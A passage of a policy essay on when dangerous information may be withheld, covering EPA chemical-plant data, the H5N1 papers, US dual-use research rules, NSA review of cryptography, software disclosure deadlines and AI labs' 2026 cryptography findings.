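In January 2017, after the explosion, EPA published a rule requiring plants to give chemical and safety information to anyone who asked and to hold a public meeting after a serious accident. The first Trump administration tried to delay the rule, but the D.C. Circuit struck down the delay, as Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Moves to Redo Chemical Disasters Safety Protections* recounts. In December 2019, EPA repealed the duty to answer requests, citing security among its reasons, but kept a requirement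 for public meetings after accidents that caused harm off site.

In March 2024, EPA restored a narrower duty, under which plants would have to answer requests only from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles. Unlike FOIA, this rule is meant to distinguish neighbours from saboteurs. A saboteur could still take a job nearby or lie about an address, but would have to give up some of the anonymity that the Justice Department had considered so important in 2000.

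That same month EPA launched a public online map of the plants. It showed the names of their hazardous chemicals and their accident histories, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group. Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* reported that the American Chemistry Council and other trade groups asked EPA to remove the map, citing security. Their request called on EPA to "immediately shut down" the map, according to a protest letter from the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025). EPA took it offline on 18 April 2025. A spokesperson said the agency was re-evaluating it, according to *Trump's EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025), an investigation by The Lever reprinted in Jacobin.

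The trade groups were right that a searchable map makes it easier to choose a target, but the 1999 Act does not restrict chemical names or accident histories. Because of the Justice Department's assessment, the government had kept only certain parts of the scenarios offline, mainly those showing how far a release could travel and whom it could reach. A company with a bad accident record also has reasons besides terrorism to want that record off a government map.

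The removal probably gave little protection. By September 2025 the coalition had published its own map showing how close the plants are to schools and hospitals, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. Attackers can use that map as easily as residents, who have lost the convenience of an official source.

In February 2026, EPA proposed revising the 2024 rule, including its provisions on information for the public (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). EDGI (2026), a group that monitors federal environmental data, responded that the agency was relying on fears of crime and terrorism and on costs that were negligible compared with the plants' revenues. EDGI added that removing the data tool had made it harder for the public to comment on the proposal.

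EPA still listed the change as a proposal in June, and the reading-room rules remained in force in August. Under the 2024 rule, plants do not have to answer their neighbours' requests until May 2027. EPA could therefore repeal the duty before plants have to comply, as it did with the previous version in 2019.

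## The bird flu papers and the rules on dangerous biology research

Journals expect biologists to publish their methods so that other scientists can repeat and check the work. This is a professional norm, unlike the law that makes chemical companies publish accident plans. In 2003 a group of 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed on a danger exception to this norm. They would change or refuse a paper if they judged that "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits" (Rappert, 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*).

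Journals have hardly ever used the editors' exception, though it looks easier to expand than any exemption in FOIA. The editors listed no forbidden subjects and gave nobody outside the journals a say. Meanwhile, the US government has tightened its control over which experiments it funds.

### Classified or unrestricted

The government's rule on publishing science dates from the Cold War, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting useful technology from American universities. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that technology was leaking by many routes, but open university research was a minor one. The panel thought a small "gray area" of research might need limits short of classification. One condition for such limits was that only the United States and friendly countries had the information. The Reagan administration did not adopt the idea, according to the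 National Academies' 2017 report *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*.

President Ronald Reagan instead issued a one-page directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. An agency that wants to control such results has to classify them, and it must consider doing so before it awards the grant. If the research is unclassified, the agency may not restrict it or its publication, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

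NSDD-189 makes it hard for an agency to keep a biology paper secret. The agency must classify the paper, not just label it sensitive and ask the university to withhold it. The paper has to meet the standard for classification, and the laboratory then needs cleared staff and secure rooms. The presidential order on classification also bars officials from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security.

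The directive's weak point is its last clause, which *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time, called a loophole because other laws can restrict unclassified research. Agencies have also strayed from the rule. FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* reported that the Defense Department placed more restrictions on unclassified research after September 2001, until a senior official ordered its agencies in 2008 to stop.

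### The request to remove the methods

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that is highly dangerous to people. Until 2011 scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread through the air between mammals, an ability that might let it cause a pandemic. Two teams with American funding found that it could evolve this ability. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent a paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent one to Nature.

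Fouchier had already alarmed people by calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark that *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* repeats. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but remove parts of the methods. It wanted the missing parts shared privately with researchers and health officials who had a legitimate need for them.

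This was much like segregability under FOIA. Everyone would get the warning that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, and only the details that could help someone make one would be withheld. Supporters of redaction could argue that most of the public benefit lay in the warning. They could also argue that a pandemic would do more harm than a delay in research and be harder to repair.

Opponents replied that the details were useful too. Health officials who knew which genetic changes to look for might spot a dangerous strain sooner. Many of the countries where H5N1 was circulating were poorer ones with little reason to cooperate with a United States that appeared to be keeping the results to itself. Redaction also couldn't remove what Bostrom calls the idea hazard, because newspapers had already reported that the experiment had worked.

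The board's plan depended on a private channel for the missing parts, and nobody managed to create one. There were several legal obstacles:

- The board could only advise. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told it that it had no authority to redact papers.
- Classification was impractical because the scientists had done the work in the open, as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out.
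- Material cut from a paper can fall under export controls, so an American might need a licence to share it with a foreign scientist, even one working in the United States.
- FOIA reaches unclassified information in an agency's files even if the agency doesn't own it. A government office that kept the full papers for approved readers would therefore have needed an exemption to refuse everyone else.

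The board had recommended an option between full publication and classification, although NSDD-189 had left no workable one. According to the National Academies, the board changed its mind partly because the government could not make anyone withhold the material.

### The reversal

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the scientists presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. The participants favoured full publication once the organisers had dealt with public concerns. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the NSABB met again in private at the end of March and received a classified briefing.

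According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that Nature's editor was "delighted".

The split over Fouchier's paper was largely about facts. The twelve experts in the majority concluded that the viruses it described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for people. The six in the minority thought the viruses did appear to be both, and that the paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term. All eighteen had read the same manuscript, heard the same authors and sat through the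 same security briefing, so they had much more to go on than a judge reading an agency's affidavit about danger.

Members also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the data to help countries monitor the virus and choose vaccine strains. The minority answered that wild viruses might evolve differently, so officials who focused on the laboratory's mutations could miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

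Later events don't settle who was right. The National Academies found no public reports of a serious biosecurity incident in the United States between the 2001 anthrax letters and 2017, but an attack with a pandemic virus would be so rare that five years without one after publication are weak evidence that publishing was safe. The absence of an attack also doesn't show that the details helped public health.

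The majority kept the danger exception in principle, saying the final paper should not include extra information that would let someone build a virus with both properties. All 18 members agreed that scientists still needed a secure way to share sensitive results.

In April 2012 the government removed from the board's charter the power to review and give guidance on specific experiments that raised new or especially complex problems. The board can still advise on these experiments if officials ask. An exception usually grows when its reviewers become weaker, but here the reviewers had themselves asked for secrecy.

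### The Dutch export licence

Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. Fouchier still had to deal with the Dutch government, which claimed a legal power that the American board lacked. It treated sending his manuscript to Science as an export of sensitive technology under European Union rules and demanded that he apply for a licence. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but the government argued that neither exemption covered Fouchier's paper.

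Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April. Science published the paper in June. Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the licence requirement, and a Dutch district court sided with the government in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, which left open whether scientists need a licence to publish such work.

The licence delayed the paper only slightly, but the legal theory behind it gives officials more power than the American board had, because a licensing office can refuse permission and the board could only make recommendations. The exemption for basic research protects scientists less than it seems to if officials decide what counts as basic. American export controls are narrower in one respect, because they don't cover what citizens tell each other inside the country.

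### How rarely journals use their exception

The H5N1 papers attracted so much attention partly because such disputes are rare. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) journals probably have the most elaborate screening. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words and the names of dangerous agents, and people separately answer a set of questions about possible misuse. The editor-in-chief looks at anything either check flags and may send it to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members.

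| Screening body | Papers examined | Flagged | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, after the 2003 guideline | 16,000 (sample) | 3 | ASM had never refused or redacted a paper over misuse by 2023 | Rappert; Gordon and colleagues |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | None refused over misuse | Rappert |
| NSABB, 2005–2012 | 6 | Officials referred all 6 | Redaction advised for two, then withdrawn | NSABB; National Academies |

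ASM sent about one paper in 5,300 for extra review, and the Nature group flagged about one in 2,600. The famous cases ended in publication. In 2005 the NSABB cleared a paper on the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic but suggested changes to the text, and Science published it without those changes. The same year, a US health official objected to a paper modelling an attack on the milk supply. The journal delayed the paper, met officials and then published it unchanged, with a commentary. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* describes later disputes over another bird flu virus and horsepox, in which the reviewers again chose publication.

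Low numbers could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that journals fail to notice them. Rappert finds the figures remarkable because the United States had spent billions of dollars after 2001 on biodefence research, the kind of work most likely to raise concern. A survey described in *One Study, Two Paths* also gives reason to doubt that most journals were looking for such papers. Its organisers wrote to 400 life-science journals, and 155 answered. Of those, only 7.7% had a written policy on research open to misuse, and 5.8% had reviewed a paper on such research in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use".

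The National Academies could not choose between the two explanations because nobody collects figures across journals on how often papers are refused or changed. Even complete figures would miss scientists who leave out a detail before submitting a paper, or never submit it. But ASM's record is harder to attribute to inattention, because its reviewers looked for material they thought should stay secret and found almost none.

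Incentives probably explain much of the difference between editors and government officials. An official loses nothing by withholding a harmless map, but a journal that cuts a paper's methods damages its own product, and scientists depend on publication for jobs and grants. These incentives protect openness, but they could also lead an editor to approve a dangerous paper. For that reason, the National Academies thought publication was a poor stage at which to make such decisions.

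A redaction did go ahead in 2013, when researchers at California's health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, which no existing antitoxin could block. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the Journal of Infectious Diseases agreed, waiving its rule that authors must release it. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* that they knew of no earlier life-science paper that had left something out for security reasons.

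Scientists later found that available antitoxins worked against the toxin. The researchers had acted sensibly on what they knew, but *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* argues that withholding the sequence may have increased the risk. For example, it could have made it harder for other laboratories to test the claim that no treatment existed, and so to correct the mistake that had justified the secrecy.

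### From the paper to the grant

In March 2012, just as the NSABB was reversing itself, the government announced a new policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results could readily be misapplied to cause serious harm. Reviewing a project before it starts has advantages over editing the final paper, because by the time a scientist submits a manuscript, colleagues have often heard the results at conferences or read a draft.

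The 2012 policy was narrow. It applied only to federally funded projects that both used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and involved one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it resist treatment. The scientist and the funding agency had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. The plan could limit where and how the scientist presented the results, or ask for voluntary redactions. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions the job of reviewing such projects and checking that scientists followed their plans.

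Agencies did not use their power under the 2012 policy to ask for redactions. In June 2017 the White House science office told the National Academies that none had reported a voluntary redaction. Under a separate 2013 framework, the health department would fund experiments like Fouchier's only if it expected scientists to share the results broadly. It is right to consider publication before funding, because a funder that can't imagine a result being published has good reason to ask whether anyone should produce it.

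The government's main worry then shifted from misuse to accidents. After serious safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, it stopped funding some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. Guidance in 2017 recommended that agencies review such projects before funding them. A 2024 policy combined the two systems and was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it did, President Donald Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices the agency issued that May and June to carry out the order.

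The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July. The table compares its definition with the earlier ones. For the 2024 policy, it uses a summary from *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, the University of Illinois Chicago's guide for its scientists.

| Policy | Organisms covered | Research covered | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
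| 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Seven kinds of experiment, if someone could directly misapply the results | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2017 | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Creating, transferring or using them | Review before funding |
| 2024 | Longer lists, plus enhanced pandemic pathogens | Work whose results someone could directly misapply, and work that makes pandemic pathogens more dangerous | Review by the institution and funder |
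| 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven outcomes, if the research could have "significant negative societal consequences" | No federal funding |

The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy closely follow the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy, but the new policy drops the list of organisms. A "biological agent" now includes any microorganism that can harm any living thing or spoil food, water or equipment, so bread mould qualifies. Only the test of "significant negative societal consequences" keeps ordinary microbiology outside the ban. Projects that might meet the definition go to a new independent review body, which can clear them for funding if it concludes that they fall outside it.

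Under the policy, these negative consequences "could include an information hazard", a term it does not define. An agency could therefore refuse to fund an experiment partly because the result would be dangerous to know. A requester can sue for a redacted paragraph and a scientist can ask for a withheld sequence, but neither can ask for a result that nobody produced. The government can now act on its concern about dangerous knowledge before any result exists, which goes much further than any journal's exception.

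Still, the ban is at most partly a secrecy measure. Much of it aims to stop a virus escaping from a laboratory, which withholding a paper would not do. Purely computational research generally remains eligible for funding. Funders also reject most dangerous and useless ideas, and nobody calls that censorship. A scientist can in theory find private money, though the government is considering controls on that too.

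Many scientists object to the policy's breadth. ASM said it would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, worried that officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. 虎嗅网, a Chinese news site, reported both comments in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

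The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The definition seems to cover research its drafters were not mainly worried about. But officials suspended those projects under the 2025 order, before the creation of the new review body, which may clear some of them. Much depends on the guidance agencies had to issue by mid-November.

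The policy leaves publication mostly to journals, which it says "should consider" special review procedures. But it has its own danger exception, under which research institutions "will avoid public release of information" that compromises national security, the safety and security of research, or confidential business information. The exception appears in a passage about oversight, so it may cover only an institution's review files. A broader reading would restrict unclassified research results, and NSDD-189 forbids such restrictions unless a statute allows them. The policy does not mention NSDD-189 or assign anyone to check what institutions withhold.

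The new review body must publish its recommendations every year, with similar omissions allowed. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declared to be outside the rules. Those audits could show how well scientists judge danger in their own work, which the journals' figures have never shown. But the public would see the results only if the body chose to publish them.

### Giving sensitive data to vetted readers

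In 2011 the NSABB wanted a way to publish a paper while giving its sensitive parts only to people who needed them. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) did this with *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous orders. The researchers, led by a team at Microsoft, found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often missed them. They warned the software's makers before publishing, much as people who find software flaws do, and helped them improve it. The updated tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

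The published paper explains the problem and the results. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and some of the code. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Reviewers with biosecurity expertise decide whether to grant access, and approved users must accept limits on how they use the material. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, so a person who needs only the less dangerous files doesn't have to pass the strictest check.

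The researchers and the journal decided what to leave out of the paper, but IBBIS decides who may see the omitted material. If scientists control access to sensitive data themselves, they can keep rivals and critics from seeing it by claiming it is dangerous. The arrangement also avoids one of the legal problems of 2012, because FOIA covers federal agencies and IBBIS is not one.

Vetting has drawbacks. A good researcher at an obscure institution may find it harder to get approval than a careless one at a famous university, and IBBIS can't recall a file once an approved user has leaked it. Vetting suited this case unusually well because the people who most needed the data were specialists in DNA screening, a small and fairly identifiable group. The H5N1 methods, by contrast, might have been useful to health ministries and laboratories in dozens of countries, some of which would have resented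 applying to a foreign committee for information about a virus circulating on their own farms.

Other researchers want to use vetted access more widely. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a 2026 paper, recommends tiered access to high-risk data and a record of who has used the data. The record would help investigators trace a leak. If the organisation holding the data also published how many applications it refused and why, outsiders could see whether vetting had come to favour well-connected applicants.

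The agreement with IBBIS also includes money to maintain the service, a way to release material that is no longer sensitive, and arrangements for a successor if IBBIS can't continue. The botulinum case shows why judgements about danger need to be reviewed, since the main reason for withholding that sequence no longer held once scientists tested the antitoxins. But someone has to review them, and the backlog of declassification appeals shows how long that can take.

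## Cryptography and software flaws: withholding with a deadline

Biologists mostly argued about whether to publish a dangerous result, while people who find flaws in software usually argue about when. Those who find a flaw tell the software's maker in private, allow a fixed time for repairs, such as 90 days, and then publish the details, even if the maker has done nothing. This is a danger exception with an end date that the company embarrassed by the flaw does not choose. The practice fits less well with cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, because nobody can repair a mathematical weakness that quickly.

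### Secrecy orders and the voluntary review of 1981

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish powerful encryption methods. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the organisers of an engineering symposium, warning that presenting papers on cryptography could break arms export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the symposium went ahead, though professors presented some students' papers to ensure they had their universities' legal backing. The government took no action, and a Senate committee found that the employee had written the letter on personal initiative.

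The government had more power over inventions. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied to patent an encryption device in October 1977 and received such an order six months later. Anyone who described the device to people other than federal agents risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal.

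Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, an Army reviewer had advised against secrecy, and the NSA was responsible for the order. The engineers took their story to the journal Science. Officials lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October, after protests and press coverage. Publicity helped get both orders lifted, but an inventor who obeyed quietly could have waited years.

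In 1980 the dispute moved to research grants. The NSA's director told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, that publishing work proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest could seriously harm national security. The two had helped invent RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. The NSF funded Adleman anyway, on condition that he let it review any results that might need classification before he published them. If the review took more than 60 days, he no longer had to wait. By contrast, an agency that misses a declassification deadline can usually keep the record secret in the meantime.

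Meanwhile, a group of nine people, including Davida and the NSA's general counsel, tried to settle the question for the whole field. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. In 1981 they recommended a voluntary scheme in which an author would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA could suggest changes, cuts or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to follow the advice.

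Only Davida dissented. He opposed any restraint on publication and argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that it needed controls.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how they resolved both cases, but does not describe any changes to the papers. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so many authors seem to have cooperated. The rate of about one problem in 23 papers is far higher than the biology journals reported, but most encryption research bears on the NSA's job, while most research on microbes doesn't bear on weapons.

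The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" result might be published before it could object, because journals received papers at the same time as the agency did. It also wanted to keep some secrets for decades, and a 60-day delay would do little to protect a code that had to last 50 years. Some machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was building equipment meant to stay in service until 2030.

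The scheme later fell out of use, probably because the field outgrew it. It had relied on a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and companies were already drawing more people into the subject. The NSA also had no way to make foreign researchers take part. In the 1990s the government concentrated on products instead. It restricted exports of strong encryption, and in April 1993 the White House announced a programme, also described as voluntary, to preserve police access to encrypted messages. ACM (1994), an association of computer scientists, examined that programme. The government eventually gave up most of these controls, and the review of papers never became compulsory, as Davida had feared it would.

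### How a disclosure deadline works

Someone who finds a software flaw normally reports it privately to the maker first, which starts a countdown to publication. The maker writes a patch, a small update that removes the flaw, and users install it. The finder then publishes the details so that other programmers can learn from the mistake and customers can judge the maker. If attackers start using the flaw before the countdown ends, the finder may publish early so that the victims learn what the attackers already know.

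CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, normally publishes them after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attacks have begun, or wait longer if the fix requires changing an established standard.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix each one. If they release a patch in time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days later, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes when the 90 days are up, though a maker that has nearly finished can get two more weeks. The limit is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. In July 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. This tells customers that information is being withheld, and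 until when, without giving attackers anything they could easily use.

In a February 2022 review, Project Zero said that makers had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it reported under the 90-day rule from 2019 to 2021, or 93%. Fixes took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Other researchers may get worse results, because a company has more reason to hurry for a famous team at Google than for an unknown student. The deadline gives makers an obvious reason to act, but these figures do not prove that it caused the improvement.

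A deadline can harm a software maker's customers, because if the maker misses it, the details of the flaw become public before they have a patch. Even a patch can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so customers who are slow to update are exposed before anyone publishes the details. But without a deadline, a maker can save money by leaving the flaw unfixed, and its customers remain at risk from anyone who finds it independently.

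AI makes it harder to choose a deadline, because a software maker that receives hundreds of reports at once needs more time, but attackers with similar tools may find the same flaws sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic said that over 99% of the flaws its model Claude Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. That suggests a backlog but doesn't show that repairs had slowed, since the company had found many of the flaws only recently. Showing a slowdown would require comparing the time from report to patch for similar flaws before and after the surge in reports.

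### Checking a document that nobody may read yet

While a deadline is running, outsiders have to trust that the finder will publish the original report rather than an edited one. A hash commitment reduces the need for that trust. The finder runs the unpublished report through a public formula, called a hash function, and publishes the short fingerprint it produces. When the report comes out, anyone can run it through the same formula and check whether the fingerprints match.

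Suppose a developer's secret report is the single word GATE, the name of a faulty program. The toy formula numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiplies each number by the letter's position in the word and adds the results. GATE gives 7×1 + 1×2 + 20×3 + 5×4 = 89. The developer publishes 89 in January and the report in April. If the developer had changed the word to DATE in the meantime, readers would get 86 instead of 89 and know that something was wrong.

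This formula would be useless in practice, because a cheat could easily find another word that gives 89, such as EBTE. A standard function such as SHA-256 produces a 64-character fingerprint, and there is no publicly known way to find two documents that share one. An attacker who suspected GATE could also run it through the formula and see that the number matched, so the developer adds a long string of random characters to the document before computing the fingerprint, and reveals the string later with the document.

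In its April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published hash commitments for reports of unpatched flaws that it was holding back. It promised to replace each hash with the report itself no later than 135 days after telling the people responsible for the software about the flaw.

A fingerprint proves only that a document existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since. The document may be wrong or leave out something important. A company could also publish fingerprints of ten test reports and later reveal only the three that made it look good. Anthropic's promise to release every report by a deadline matters here because readers can count the fingerprints and see which reports it never released.

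### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies' joint statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

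They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies had revealed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some systems in use. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre's confirmation makes it unlikely that the finding was invented or trivial. But Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms either, and referred questions about the secrecy to the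 NSA, so cryptographers outside government still could not check the finding.

The companies set no release date. They also did not publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their findings. A fingerprint would have let them prove later what they knew on 5 December, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. That proof could matter if people dispute who found the weaknesses first or how serious they looked at the time.

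Anthropic had handled a different result more openly a few days earlier. Its researchers had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. The company showed the work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published it two weeks later, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Otto (2026) had reported the group's launch the day before in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. The group judged that attacking the current standards this way would take vastly more computation than older methods. Anthropic had also published two other attacks in July, neither of which affected any system in use, according to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

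| Information | Who received it first | Longest normal wait before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Adleman's results, if they might need classification (1980) | NSF | 60 days, unless the government classified them |
| Flaws reported to CERT/CC | The software's maker | 45 days |
| Flaws found by Project Zero | The software's maker | 90 days, or 30 days after a patch released in time |
| Unpatched flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview | The people responsible for the software | 135 days |
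| Anthropic's lattice results | Outside cryptographers and the US government | 14 days |
| Weaknesses announced on 5 December 2026 | The US government | No limit announced |

Anthropic therefore published the results that threatened nobody and withheld the ones that affected systems in use, as one would expect of a company using a danger exception honestly. But the government had a say in the decision, so it is weaker evidence of the company's honesty than if Anthropic had decided alone.

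### What the missing details cost

The warnings frightened people who had no means of judging them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described how the lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin's price plunged. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a US official felt it necessary to say that people did not need to hoard food.

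Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, worried that panic would lead organisations to replace their encryption too quickly and break important systems. His *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) also describes how specialists tried to work out the affected algorithm from the NSA's advice about which methods to stop using. Hiding the name protected very little if they guessed right, but if they guessed wrong, some organisations may now be replacing the wrong algorithm first.

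The secrecy did less harm to defenders than this suggests, because the NSA still told operators which methods to remove and which to use instead. Someone who runs a bank's website needs that list much more than an explanation of the mathematics, so the government could provide most of the public benefit without publishing an attack. The missing details matter more to cryptographers, who want to know whether related methods are weak too.

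Some of those cryptographers could have checked the claim. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that outsiders can easily verify a complete attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers keys. Claims that an attack has become faster are harder to verify, and experts often have to read the argument. The companies could have shown a complete attack to a few trusted reviewers, as Anthropic did with the lattice results, or used a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that someone has a working method without revealing it. Such proofs do not solve everything. Google kept a major quantum computing result secret to prevent misuse, and Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that the secrecy backfired.

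The more serious problem is who decides when the secrecy ends. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it might find an unpublished weakness useful. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about these weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can answer that, but the conflict of interest exists either way. By contrast, a software company that wants to hide its flaw does not control Project Zero's disclosure deadline.

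The NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a "first look" at important findings, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be binding. Its two anonymous sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the agency's request. The NSA disputes that it is slowing AI, Barrett reported on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

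A right to see findings first would revive the idea of the 1981 scheme. Under that scheme, authors could send their papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time, appeal to a committee on which NSA appointees were a minority, and ignore the result. If the new rules are compulsory and lack those protections, they will resemble what Davida warned against. One of the sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if officials classified it.

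There is a reasonable case for giving the government a role. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was right to decide "who sees what when", because code-breaking is such a large national security issue. A company can't easily judge which military systems depend on an algorithm or which adversaries could exploit a weakness. That is a reason for officials to advise on timing, but it does not by itself justify an indefinite delay.

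### Why a deadline suits some secrets better than others

A deadline works well for an ordinary software flaw because a patch makes the details much less dangerous to publish. The maker can often write a patch in weeks, and many devices install it automatically, so most users no longer have the flaw by the time the finder publishes.

A mathematical weakness lasts as long as people use the affected method. Replacing the method means changing websites, bank systems, phones and equipment that may be hard to reach. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and an American presidential order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. A 90-day limit would expire long before most of that work was done.

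Replacing a faulty encryption method protects new messages but not the copies of old ones that adversaries have stored. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read when they are able to. Publishing an attack could therefore let them read old medical records or the names of informants, years after everyone had stopped using that method.

A recipe for a dangerous virus can be worse still, as the disputes over biology papers showed, because no update makes people immune to the virus. A fixed publication date would be arbitrary if nobody expected the danger to fall by then.

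Secrecy also becomes less useful as other people make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within a few months, and they pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that is roughly right, foreign researchers could find the same weaknesses years before banks and governments finish replacing the affected methods. For this kind of knowledge, setting a date to review the secrecy makes more sense than setting a date to publish, provided that someone other than the people keeping the secret does the review.

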